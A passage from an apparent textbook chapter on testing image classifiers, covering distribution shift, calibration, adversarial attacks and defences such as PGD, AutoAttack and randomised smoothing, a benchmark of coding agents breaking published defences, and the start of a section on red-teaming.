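The corruption error is 210/350, or 60%, for noise and 150/300, or 50%, for fog, so the mean is 55%. The new model makes roughly half as many errors as AlexNet on damaged images, but it also makes far fewer on undamaged ones. A second measure, relative corruption error, subtracts each model's error rate on undamaged images before dividing. This gives (210 − 50)/(350 − 200), or 107%, for noise and (150 − 50)/(300 − 200), or 100%, for fog. By this measure the new model is no more robust than AlexNet, because damage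 lowers its accuracy by at least as much.

The first real results were similar. ResNet-50 had an error rate of 23.9% on undamaged photos, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%, and a mean corruption error of 76.7%. On the relative measure, networks had hardly improved since AlexNet and may have got slightly worse. Those networks are now old, but the average still hides detail. ResNet-50's corruption error was 57% for changes in brightness and 89% for blur like that from frosted glass. The mean also ignores how serious each mistake is, so the photo company would do better to damage the photos in its own test suite and count the accusing and animal labels.

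### New photos, places and cameras

Damaging a photo with software doesn't change its subject or composition, so testers need new photos to see how a model handles those changes. The photos in ImageNetV2 were collected by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as possible. Even so, *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports that small differences in the procedure were enough to change models' accuracy substantially. When researchers repeated the exercise for CIFAR-10, another standard collection, people recognised the old and new photos about equally well, so the new ones weren't simply harder. Another test set, ObjectNet, deliberately varies the background, the angle of view and other things that ordinary collections leave to photographers' habits.

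WILDS is a set of tests based on shifts from real applications. Miller and colleagues used three of its tasks:

- **Satellite images.** The model trains on pictures from 2002 to 2013 and has to classify land use in pictures from 2016 to 2018. Its score is its accuracy in the region where it does worst.
- **Wildlife photos.** The model identifies animals in pictures from automatic cameras in places it has never seen, with different angles, lighting and backgrounds.
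- **Tissue samples.** The model looks for breast-cancer tumours in slides from a hospital that supplied none of the training images.

### Shortcut learning

A model can do well on familiar images by relying on a clue that often accompanies the label but isn't what the label means, which researchers call shortcut learning. For example, a model meant to detect collapsed lungs might instead detect the chest drains used to treat them. A held-out test set rarely exposes a shortcut, because the clue works as well there as it did in training.

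Testing on images from a source that supplied no training data is more likely to expose a model's reliance on an incidental clue, since the clue may be missing there. Hospitals, for example, stain and scan tissue slides differently. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on slides from a new one. The task has two possible answers, so 50% is no better than guessing at random.

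A model that relied on the colour of the stain could fail in this way, but the experiment doesn't prove that any of the models did. Randomly altering the training images, a common way to stop models depending on superficial details, made the spread much smaller but didn't eliminate it. Part of the spread may also come from the test, because patches cut from the same slide aren't independent.

A perturbation test can confirm that a classifier relies on a shortcut. If the photo company suspects that the "wedding" label depends on white dresses, it can photograph the same couples in white and in red and compare the results. If it has no specific shortcut in mind, it can leave all images from certain countries or camera models out of the training set, then test on those images to see where accuracy drops sharply.

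### Are these tests redundant?

Collecting photos from new places is expensive, and there is a serious argument that it's unnecessary. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar images against its accuracy on shifted ones. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a line. With 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2, the line's $R^2$, the share of the variation that it accounts for, was 0.996. In several tasks, changing a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it more images of the same kind moved it along the line but not off it. A company could therefore choose the model with the best familiar accuracy and expect it to be the best on new photos too. (Miller and colleagues don't go this far themselves, and call for more research on how widely the pattern holds.)

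The lines are straight only after a change of scale called the probit, $\Phi^{-1}$, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Miller and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified world in which the images of two classes form two round clouds of points. A shift moves the clouds' centres closer together or further apart by a factor $\alpha$, changes their width by a factor $\gamma$ and pushes the centres in a random direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random push is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to whatever direction a classifier uses to tell the clouds apart, so it has little effect. All that remains is the change in distance relative to width, which is the same for every classifier:

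$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy})$$

If $\alpha/\gamma$ is 0.7, a model with 97.7% accuracy on familiar images falls to 91.9% on unfamiliar ones, and a model with 84.1% falls to 75.8%. The first model is still more accurate.

The tests are redundant only if such a line exists for the product's shifts. The tissue task has none, and among wildlife models trained from scratch, $R^2$ was only 0.54. In the simplified world, the line should break if a shift changes the shape of the clouds, and experiments on CIFAR-10 photos match that prediction. When the team added plain random noise to the photos, $R^2$ was 0.44, but when they gave the noise the same statistical shape as the photos, it rose to 0.93. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports that on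 several real datasets, the models that did better on familiar images did worse on shifted ones, so anyone choosing by familiar accuracy was bound to miss the best model. A company has to test some of its own users' photos to find out which of these patterns they follow.

The model also has to follow the line, and models trained on other data may not. Miller and colleagues tested models trained on ImageNet on CIFAR-10 without further training, and these lost less accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 photos than the usual line predicted. On the wildlife photos, models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from the rest. Developers now commonly start from a model someone else has trained, so a company would have to find out which line its model follows.

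An $R^2$ close to 1 across hundreds of models, from poor to excellent, also doesn't help much in choosing between two good ones. For example, the near-identical ResNet-50 copies performed differently on pixelated photos.

The most important objection for safety is that accuracy doesn't measure how severe a model's mistakes are. The line might correctly predict that the photo app's accuracy will fall from 95% to 90% in dim light, but it can't predict how severe the extra mistakes will be. The argument is a good reason to start with the most accurate model, but developers still need to test that model for specific hazards, in the conditions users will create, before they release it.

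### Snow by degrees

Most collections of real photos record whether there is snow, but not how much. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make the severity of snow and other shifts adjustable. For each class of object and each shift, they trained a small addition to the generator's weights. Multiplying the addition by a larger number makes the snow heavier but leaves the picture's layout much the same. The benchmark has about 192,000 images covering 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts, of which six are weather or dust and eight are styles such as cartoons, sketches and tattoos.

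The team tested more than 40 classifiers and recorded each one's failure point, the lowest shift strength at which it misclassifies a given picture. With snow, failures built up gradually as the strength increased. In the cartoon style, many failures came suddenly at a strength of about 1.5, possibly because models started labeling the pictures "comic book", an ImageNet label that is arguably not a mistake. The models' ranking could also change with strength. In the painting style, a standard vision transformer (a common type of network) did better than its rivals when the shift was weak and worse when it was strong, so a test at one strength could have picked the wrong model.

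These results also give more recent evidence of how much classifiers have improved. ResNet-50 correctly classified 91% of the unshifted pictures and 72% of the most strongly shifted ones. A large version of DINOv2, which learned from images without human labels, dropped less, from 92% to 86%. The study didn't include general models that answer in sentences, so it's weak evidence about those.

Whether ConvNeXt is less robust than DeiT3 depends on whether one measures the accuracy a model loses or the accuracy it still has. ConvNeXt is slightly better on ImageNet's ordinary photos, at 83.8% against 83.7%, but loses more accuracy as the shifts get stronger, which looks like an exception to the accuracy trend. However, it also starts higher on the generated pictures, and at the greatest strength both models are right 79% of the time. When Dünkel and colleagues corrected for the trend linking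 accuracy on familiar and shifted images, ConvNeXt came out ahead.

These results are valid only if a generated picture of a dog in snow still shows a dog. In a sample that the team labelled to develop its filter, about 29% of the pictures at the greatest strength were no longer clear examples of their class. The filter, which combines four automatic checks, removed 88% of the bad pictures and 12% of the good ones. People then looked at 300 pictures from the finished benchmark and found three that didn't show the right class, an error rate of 1% with a 95% upper bound of about 2.6%. The benchmark is accurate enough to compare models whose scores differ by ten points, but not to test whether a model meets the photo company's limit of 0.01% for accusing labels.

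The setting is also an imprecise measure of a shift's strength. At 1.0, viewers could clearly identify the shift in only 24% of pictures. Generated weather may be too easy a test. A ResNet-50 trained for a different benchmark correctly classified about 95% of the generated pictures at settings up to 1.5, but only 68% of real photos taken in bad weather. The team thinks the real photos were also harder for other reasons, such as poor image quality, and users' photos will have those problems too.

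### Green cars and combined damage

Testers can also change what is in the scene instead of making a condition stronger. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, SeFaR, that starts from a written requirement, such as that a car must not accelerate when a vehicle is close in front of it. The tool takes images on which the model meets the requirement and has an image editor change something that shouldn't matter, like the colour of the vehicle in front. If the model now fails, a second program compares the two images and describes the differences in words. SeFaR groups these descriptions and runs a narrower test on each of the most common ones.

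The team tried the method on a driving model from a simulator, an object detector for a NASA test rover and a model that finds big rocks in pictures of Mars. The driving model broke the rule in 39.7% of tests when the vehicle in front was made green, compared with 11.3% when it was made blue. Testers would be unlikely to list green cars as a hazard. Dust storms on Mars caused failures in 2.4% of tests, and strong winds and sun glare caused none. On average, 16.3% of tests exposed a failure, but this figure is too high as a measure of how fragile the models are, because the team had left out most of the combinations in which the first round found no failures.

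An edit can also invalidate the test by removing the vehicle or hiding the traffic light. By the team's measure, 93.4% of the edited images still met the requirement's conditions, but automatic classifiers, which can be wrong, made most of these judgements. The classifiers passed the fewest images, 71.4%, when the editor changed the density of trees, though the team looked at examples and thought the images were fine. If the 6.6% of all edited images that didn't pass really were invalid, and the models failed on all of them, they could account for roughly two-fifths of the failures. If the photo company edited people's clothes or surroundings to see whether an animal label appears, somebody would have to check that the editor hadn't added an animal.

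Conditions also occur together. If 90% of labels survive dim light and 80% survive blur, 72% should survive both if the two act independently, but often they don't. Testing every combination soon takes a lot of computation. With three kinds of damage, each either absent or at one of five strengths, there are 216 combinations. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) runs only the 91 that involve at most two kinds of damage, then trains a small statistical model on the results to predict the other 125.

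They tested TestifAI on models for handwritten digits, everyday objects, traffic signs and driving scenes, and on one language model. Its predictions of average accuracy over groups of combinations, including some with four kinds of damage, were typically off by no more than 7 percentage points. It needed 60–80% fewer runs of the model than full testing. In the hardest region, where all three kinds of damage were strong, the largest error was about 11 points. These predictions are far too coarse to check a limit of 1 in 10,000, but the photo company could use them to choose which combinations to run real tests on.

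A model shouldn't fail a safety test because it can't identify a photo that nobody could. TestifAI leaves the user to decide whether a combination still makes a fair test. Arif and colleagues tried an automatic measure of how realistic the damaged images were, but found that of two images from equally rated sets, one could be easy to recognise and the other unrecognisable.

### Whether a model signals its own doubt

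No suite can include every shift, so it matters whether a model's scores fall when it is out of its depth. A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. To measure this, testers group the labels into bands by score and compare each band's average score with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of labels in each band:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{average score}_b\bigr|$$

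Suppose the photo company takes the top label for each of 1,000 dim photos:

| Band | Photos | Average score | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 600 | 0.95 | 510 (85%) |
| 0.8 or below | 400 | 0.65 | 240 (60%) |

The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The app is overconfident in both bands. The company might have measured an error of only 0.01 in daylight, so it needs to repeat the calculation for each kind of shift.

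A model can have a low calibration error and still classify badly. If 10% of photos contain a dog, a model that gives "dog" a score of 0.1 on every photo is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which photos contain dogs. Because calibration error is an average, it also barely reflects rare errors, such as a few photos of people labeled as animals with scores of 0.99, which no threshold would stop.

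Abstention means giving no label, or passing the image to a person, when the model's confidence is low. Testers measure what share of images the model still labels and how often those labels are wrong. If the photo company shows only labels that score above 0.8, it labels 60% of the dim photos, and the error rate falls from 25% to 15%. The company should report both figures and compare them between groups. If the app gave no label to 10% of photos of lighter-skinned people and 40% of photos of darker-skinned people, it would show fewer insulting labels, but darker-skinned users would find fewer of the photos of themselves when they searched.

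Objects outside the vocabulary are the hardest test of abstention, and the result can depend on the formula for the scores. Suppose a model has only two labels and gives a photo of a pangolin a raw number of −2 for "dog" and −6 for "cat", meaning that the pangolin resembles neither. Softmax depends only on the difference between the two numbers, so "dog" scores 0.98. The sigmoid gives "dog" only 0.12, which is low enough for the app to show no label. The company can test this with photos of objects outside the vocabulary. If the app shows no label for any of 3,000 photos, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the rate of false labels, but only for objects like those tested.

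## Testing against deliberate attacks

Some people deliberately alter or arrange images to make a classifier fail. Such an image is called an adversarial example. A model that performs well despite accidental damage, such as blur or darkness, may have no resistance to deliberate damage, so testers have to measure resistance to each separately.

### The threat model

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and is able to change. Testers write it first, because "robust" means little until they have said which attacker they have in mind. Here are two attackers that the photo company might consider:

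| | A prankster with an account | An expert with a copy of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get an animal label onto a classmate's photo | Get an animal label onto a politician's press photo |
| Knowledge | That the app labels photos | The network's design and all its weights |
| Access | Uploads photos and sees the labels | Runs the model privately, as often as needed |
| Permitted changes | Any edit at all | Changes too small for a picture editor to notice |

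An attack that uses the model's weights is called white-box, and one that uses only its outputs is called black-box. If the company puts the model inside its phone app, it should assume that somebody will extract the weights. If it keeps the model on its own servers, it can limit how many photos each account submits. (An attacker who can tamper with the training images might plant a fault in the model itself, which takes a different kind of search to find.)

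Testers usually assume the attacker has full knowledge of the model, because a model that resists an expert will also resist an amateur who makes the same changes to an image. But a prankster who knows less may change the image more, so a good result against the expert doesn't show that the model is safe from the prankster.

The attacker's goal also matters. Most published tests are untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as a success, so changing "beach" to "coast" counts the same as changing "person" to "gorilla". The photo company needs a targeted test, which counts an attack as a success only if it produces a label on the company's forbidden list.

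### Searching for the worst small change

Training a classifier means reducing its loss, a number that is high when the correct label gets a low score. An attack does the reverse. Given an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the tester looks for the change $\delta$ that makes the loss $L$ as large as possible without exceeding a size limit $\epsilon$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L\bigl(f(x+\delta),\, y\bigr)$$

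The input $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example if the model $f$ gives it a wrong label. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) uses essentially this definition.

The $p$ specifies how to measure the size of a change. With $p=\infty$, the size is the largest change to any one of the image's numbers. The usual limit for small test images is 8/255, or 8 levels on a colour scale from 0 to 255, so a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. With $p=2$, the size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colours on a scale from 0 to 1. In an image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 numbers, a limit of 0.5 allows a change of half the full range to one number, or about 2.3 levels out of 255 to all of them.

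Small changes to a photo can have a large effect because they add up. A simplified classifier might multiply each of the 150,528 numbers in a photo by a weight, typically about 0.001 in size, and add the results. If an attacker moves every number by 4/255 in the direction that favours the wrong label, the total shifts by about 2.4, enough to overturn a lead of 2 for the right label. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by only 0.006.

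A neural network isn't a simple sum, so the best direction changes as the image changes. The standard search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The gradient of the loss shows, for each number in the image, whether raising it would increase or decrease the loss. PGD takes a small step in the direction that increases the loss, brings any change that has gone past the limit back to it, and repeats:

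$$\delta_{t+1} = \text{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Bigl(\delta_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_\delta L(f(x+\delta_t), y)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

This version is for $p=\infty$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. With a step of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255, a colour value of 100 might go to 102, 104, 106 and 108, then stay there or turn back. The tester keeps every value within the normal range for an image, and often repeats the search from several random starting points. For the photo company's targeted test, PGD would raise the highest score among the animal labels instead of the general loss.

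The result is the model's robust accuracy, the share of test images that it still labels correctly after the attack. This is an upper limit on the true figure. If PGD makes the model mislabel 300 of 1,000 photos, a better search might make it mislabel 500.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences. Some use adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples. Others use a second model to detect and reject altered images, or try to clean up each image before classifying it. Many did well in their developers' tests but failed when other researchers tested them. Carlini and colleagues count more than 30 peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. Breaking a defence is so routine that researchers tend to publish only when they can break several that fail for the same reason. Individual papers have broken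 eight, nine, ten or 13 at once.

A common cause is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient useless to the attacker but doesn't remove the adversarial examples. Suppose the photo app rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying a picture. A very small change to a value of 100 still rounds to 96, so the loss doesn't change and the gradient is zero. With no direction to follow, PGD stays where it started. The test therefore records a failed attack on every photo. But a change from 100 to 104 can move the rounded value from 96 to 112, so small changes can still have large effects, and a search that doesn't need the gradient can find them.

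Testers deal with this by designing an attack for the particular defence, called an adaptive attack. For the rounding defence, they can calculate the gradient as if the app didn't round, then test the resulting images on the real app. If a defence uses randomness, they average the gradient over many runs. Some defences use diffusion models to add noise to an image and then remove it. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of nine sources combined with a testing tool, reports that these defences failed once researchers calculated the gradient correctly and sampled enough random runs.

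Some warning signs are easy to check. Accuracy should fall to zero when the limit on changes is so large that the attacker could replace the whole picture. If it doesn't, the attack is broken. A black-box attack also shouldn't do much better than a white-box one, since the white-box attacker has more information. Talluri's tool flags possible masking when the black-box attack is ahead by more than 15 percentage points.

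### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adaptive attacks take a skilled person days or weeks, and two testers may design different ones. AutoAttack is a standard alternative that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks in turn: two versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, one that looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and a black-box search that uses only the model's scores. The black-box search is useful against gradient masking because it needs no gradient. According to Talluri, AutoAttack's developers tested more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy than previously reported for all but one, often by more than ten percentage points.

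RobustBench is a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. An early version, with entries up to about the end of 2020, shows how misleading ordinary accuracy can be. One published defence scored 93.79% on unaltered pictures but 0.26% under attack, barely better than an undefended model's 0.00%. RobustBench's maintainers argue that adaptive tests are valuable but can't be standardised, so they instead accept only models that generally have non-zero gradients, give the same output every time for the same input, and don't run an optimisation while classifying. These rules exclude many of the defences that AutoAttack would be likely to overrate.

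The table below shows the top entries on four of its lists. The first two rows give RobustBench's standings in early April 2026. The others come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which analysed the leaderboard in July. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of tiny photos sorted into 10 and 100 categories.

| Test images | Limit on the change | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
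| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per number | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per number | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per number | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 in total ($p=2$) | 95.51% | 87.28% |

The last two figures may be too high. Both come from models that use MeanSparse, which is added to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal signals. On the first CIFAR-10 list, a MeanSparse model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but RobustBench lowered its score to 73.10% after an adaptive attack. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lowered another MeanSparse model's score from 44.78% to 42.25% for the same reason. Bunzel uses the AutoAttack figures, so he still ranks MeanSparse first on all four lists.

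Progress has been slow. The best CIFAR-10 score at the 8/255 limit was 65.87% in the early version, about eight points lower than in 2026, and Bunzel found no model on the leaderboard more recent than 2024. The leaderboard misses some progress, though. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports training a giant model on images from across the web and beating the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 points, but that model isn't the top ImageNet entry in Bunzel's analysis.

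Robustness also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with undefended ones. Where he could find a published figure for exactly the same network design, the robust models averaged 4 to 14 points lower, depending on the list, and 8.5 points lower for ImageNet. The undefended figures come from other people's papers, and differences in training could explain part of the gap. Still, a company that adopts adversarial training to stop a few pranksters may give millions of ordinary users more wrong labels, some of them insulting. It therefore needs to rerun its whole safety suite on the defended model.

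Even the best CIFAR-10 model fails on more than a quarter of images when attacked. The photo company can't reasonably require a failure rate of at most one in 10,000 against an expert who has the model's weights, because no published defence comes close to that rate. It could instead set a limit for attackers who see only the labels, and reduce the harm in other ways, such as keeping the weights private or blocking animal labels on photos of people.

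### Weak classes behind the average

Robust accuracy is an average over all the test images, so it can hide a label that is easy to attack. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, split one robustness measure, the GREAT Score, by label. For each image, the measure takes the lead of the correct label's score $s_y$ over its nearest rival:

$$g(x) = \sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\Bigl(s_y - \max_{j\ne y} s_j,\; 0\Bigr)$$

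If the correct label scores 0.8 and the next 0.3, $g$ is about 0.63. Under the method's assumptions, no change smaller than $g$ (with $p=2$) can alter the label. The calculation uses only the model's ordinary scores, so it doesn't require running an attack.

Shah and colleagues applied this to 17 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench and five ImageNet models. "Cat" was the weakest label in 13 of the CIFAR-10 models and "dog" in the other four, probably because the two animals look alike. One model averaged 0.488, but scored 0.652 on cars and 0.218 on cats. Two of the ImageNet models scored 0.000 on at least one label, which means they had essentially no guarantee for it.

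The team also concludes that more robust models treat labels less equally, but this depends on how one measures inequality. The absolute gap between the strongest and weakest labels tends to be larger in models with higher averages. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the average, tends to be lower in these models. It ranges from 0.105 to 0.142 in the five CIFAR-10 models with the highest averages, and from 0.192 to 0.327 in the five with the lowest. The better models have wider gaps mainly because all their scores are higher, and even their weakest labels usually score higher than those of models with lower averages.

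The scores also rely on generated images that may not resemble real ones closely enough. Still, the photo company can use the same idea in any attack test by reporting results separately for each forbidden label and each group of people.

### Randomised smoothing

Attacks can show that a model is weak but can't prove that it is robust. Certification is an attempt to prove that no change within some limit can alter the model's label. Randomised smoothing is the best-known certification method for large networks, and Talluri credits it to a 2019 paper by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter.

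The method builds a new classifier around the old one. It makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Say the most common label appears with a probability of at least $p_A$, and any other label with a probability of at most $p_B$. Then no change smaller than the following radius, measured with $p=2$, can alter the smoothed classifier's answer:

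$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr)$$

As before, $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit. The guarantee works because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. Most of the shifted cloud overlaps the original, so the winning label's probability can fall only gradually. Without other assumptions about the rival labels, $p_B$ is $1-p_A$ and the formula becomes $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

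Testers can't calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so they estimate it from a sample of noisy copies. If the network labels all 1,000 copies "person", $p_A$ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the radius is then about 0.62. Using 100,000 copies would raise the radius only to about 0.95 and take 100 times as much computing.

Attacks and certificates together bound the smoothed model's robust accuracy. If the method certifies 400 of 1,000 correctly labelled photos at a given limit, and attacks within that limit succeed on 350, the model's robust accuracy on those photos is between 40% and 65%.

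The guarantee leaves several things uncovered:

- **Changes beyond the radius.** Moving every number in a 224 by 224 photo by 4/255 gives a change of size 6.1, about ten times the radius of 0.62.
- **Other kinds of change.** Turning or cropping a photo slightly can alter so many numbers that the result lies far outside the radius.
- **Wrong answers.** The method certifies that a label is stable, and if the model calls a person a gorilla on nearly every noisy copy, it will certify "gorilla".
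- **The original model.** Only the smoothed version has the guarantee, and it may be less accurate because it has to classify noisy pictures.

Smoothing would also be expensive, because at 1,000 copies per photo, the photo app would have to run its model 100 billion times a day. The company could reasonably use it for a few high-risk decisions but not for all its labels. Even for those decisions, the formula covers only the single most common label, but the app can show several, so the company would have to apply the formula to a yes-or-no question, such as whether any animal label appears.

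### Do tiny pixel changes resemble real attacks?

Most of this research assumes that attackers make changes too small to see. Critics object that real attackers are rarely so constrained, and their argument has three steps:

1. Attackers use the easiest method that achieves their goal.
2. Few of them need the altered image to look like a particular original.
3. Without that constraint, there are easier methods than calculating tiny changes, such as trying many ordinary photos until one fails.

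It follows that a high score against tiny changes doesn't show that a product is safe from the attackers it will face.

The first step is hard to dispute, although some people attack systems for the challenge or to publish a result. The second depends on the product. The prankster in the photo app can upload a picture of a classmate in a fur hat, and nobody will compare it with an original, but the person altering a politician's press photo needs it to look normal, or newspapers won't print it. A company can tell whether this step holds only by listing its likely attackers. The third is plausible for the photo app, where even with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, someone with enough photos and patience would eventually succeed.

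Defenders of the tests argue that small changes are a minimum standard, since a model that fails when the attacker can change each colour value by 8 levels will also fail when the attacker can change it by 50. This is true, but it makes a failed test much more informative than a passed one. They also argue that a precise limit lets different teams compare results, which they can't do with "any realistic edit". On the early version of RobustBench's site, the maintainers defended the research partly by pointing to other uses, such as making models easier to interpret or adapt to new tasks. They said they began with these limits because they were the best studied, and planned to add others.

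Tests with tiny changes are useful for comparing defences and for finding out how fragile a model is, but the critics are right that a company deciding whether to release a model also has to test the edits its likely attackers would make.

Printed patches and stickers are closer to a physical attack. The attacker can change a small area as much as they like but can't touch the rest of the scene. A patch covering 1% of a 224 by 224 photo contains about 1,500 numbers. Changing each by half the full range gives a change of size 19, about 30 times the smoothing radius calculated above, so neither that certificate nor a test at 4/255 covers such a patch.

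A patch that works on a digital image may fail once it is printed and photographed in glare or from a different distance or angle. Testers should therefore photograph it under a planned range of conditions and report how often it works in each. They should also test a plain patch of the same size, because any patch might cover something the model uses to classify the image.

The rest of the product can also affect whether an attack succeeds. A car might read a road sign in five video frames and accept a reading only if at least four agree. If a sticker causes the same misreading in 40% of frames, and the frames are independent, the car will accept the wrong sign about 9% of the time. But frames from one approach share the same light and angle, so they aren't independent, and the rate could be as high as 40%. It could be zero if the car checks the sign against a map. An attack's success rate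 on the classifier alone is therefore a poor guide to its success rate on a finished vehicle, which has to be tested on a closed track.

### Can AI agents do the testing?

Few people have the expertise to design adaptive attacks, so it would help if AI could do it. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure whether language-model agents, which write and run their own code, can break published defences without help. An agent gets the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return versions altered by no more than a set amount. They suggest counting an attack as successful if it cuts the model's accuracy to less than half its original level. Scoring needs no human judge, because it only involves running the defended model on the returned images and counting the errors.

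The team started with 612,495 papers and selected 211 varied defences with public code. They couldn't get most of the code to run within a few hours, often because it relied on outdated software. The final set has 51 implementations from 46 papers, along with 24 simplified versions written for a self-study course.

Existing general-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so the team built an agent that works in four stages. It gets the defended model running, makes it possible to calculate a gradient, tries a single attack step to see whether the gradient is useful, and then runs a full attack with many steps. Here is how far the best agent for the real defences, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got with the 51:

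| Stage | Defences that reached it |
|---|---|
| Model running | 31 |
| Gradient available | 22 |
| Single step works | 13 |
| Full attack works | 11 |

The agents failed most often before the attack started, because they couldn't get messy research code to run. None of them broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that version didn't have. When an agent got a single step to work, it usually got the full attack to work too. Most of the remaining failures were due to masked gradients that the agents couldn't repair.

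Scores on the course exercises were a poor guide to performance on real code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises but only six or nine of the 51 real defences (the paper gives both figures). Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke only 13 exercises but did better on the real code, so a company choosing between the two by exercise score would pick the one that broke fewer real defences.

These models are more than a year old, and newer ones are much better at programming, so the figures probably understate what agents can do now. They are still useful for interpreting an agent's failure. Suppose the photo company thinks there is an 80% chance that its defence can be broken, and its agent breaks 21% of breakable defences. If the agent fails, the chance falls only to about 76%. A success would prove that the defence can be broken, and attempts are cheap, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence in the study.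 It makes sense to run an agent first and hire an expert if it fails.

### Assumptions that nobody has tested

Talluri lists eight assumptions behind published robustness results that, in his view, researchers rely on without checking. The most serious is that resisting a fixed set of attacks shows that a model is safe. AutoAttack dates from 2020, and a defence can be designed, deliberately or not, to resist only its four attacks. The reduced MeanSparse scores are a small example. A company should record which attacks it ran and when, and treat a robustness score as out of date when a stronger attack appears.

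His next assumption is that average robustness is close to worst-case robustness. Suppose three attacks each fool a model on 40% of photos. If they fool it on the same photos, the model withstands all three on 60%, but if the failures barely overlap, it may withstand all three on none. Talluri cites MultiRobustBench, a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the best attack, the models did worse than random guessing.

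In his own test of ten CIFAR-10 models, robust accuracy fell by an average of 12.3 points when he averaged the results over several ways of measuring the size of a change, and by 23.5 points when he took the worst result. His abstract describes the 23.5 points as the gap between the average and the worst case, but in his detailed results that gap is 11.2 points. The figures also depend on how large a change he allowed under each measure, since there is no natural way to equate sizes across measures.

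The other six are narrower:

- A quick score based on how well a network separates its classes, which Talluri uses to screen models, also works for newer network designs.
- Agents that do well on exercises will do well on real code.
- One random run is enough to test a defence that behaves randomly.
- Continually retraining a model against new attacks keeps it safe after release.
- A popular form of adversarial training, TRADES, gives reliable results at its default settings.
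- The model files on a leaderboard match the published code.

Some of these are known to be false in particular cases. AutoAdvExBench contradicts the one about exercises, and the diffusion defences failed partly because testers had used too few random runs.

Talluri's tool is meant to address these problems, but its evidence is weak. It flagged 92% of 12 configurations with known gradient masking, or about 11 of them. He had chosen the alarm threshold using the same 12, so the result doesn't show how well the tool would do on others. One of its three signals, as he defines it, goes off when the average gradient is large, so the rounding defence, which makes the gradient zero, wouldn't trigger it. The tool needs two signals to raise an alarm, so it could miss this defence, one of the simplest forms of masking. Before relying on any such tool, the photo company could build the rounding defence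 into a copy of its own model and check whether the tool raises an alarm.

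## How a red team searches for unknown failures

A red team looks for failures that nobody has listed. The photo company's safety suite covers the hazards its staff could name, and an attack algorithm such as PGD searches for changes to a given photo that cause a specified kind of error. A red team chooses each test after seeing the result of the last, so it can investigate problems that weren't in the original plan.

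| Activity | What people fix beforehand | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The images, the correct labels and the metric | A rate that they can compare between models |
| Attack algorithm | The kind of error to cause and the permitted changes | Altered images that fool the model |
| Audit | The standard that the developer must meet | A judgement on whether the developer meets it |
| Red-teaming | The product, the kinds of harm and the time available | A set of failures, with directions for reproducing them |

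A red team may run attack algorithms, and an auditor may ask to see a red team's records, but these are separate activities. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, cites a warning from computer security that red-teaming "is not an audit". Engineers who confuse the two and think they are being graded may keep quiet about the weaknesses they know of.

### An exercise from start to finish

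Most of the questions that Feffer and colleagues suggest asking before, during and after a red-teaming exercise for generative AI also apply to an image classifier. Suppose the photo company gives a red team three weeks with the next version of its labeller.

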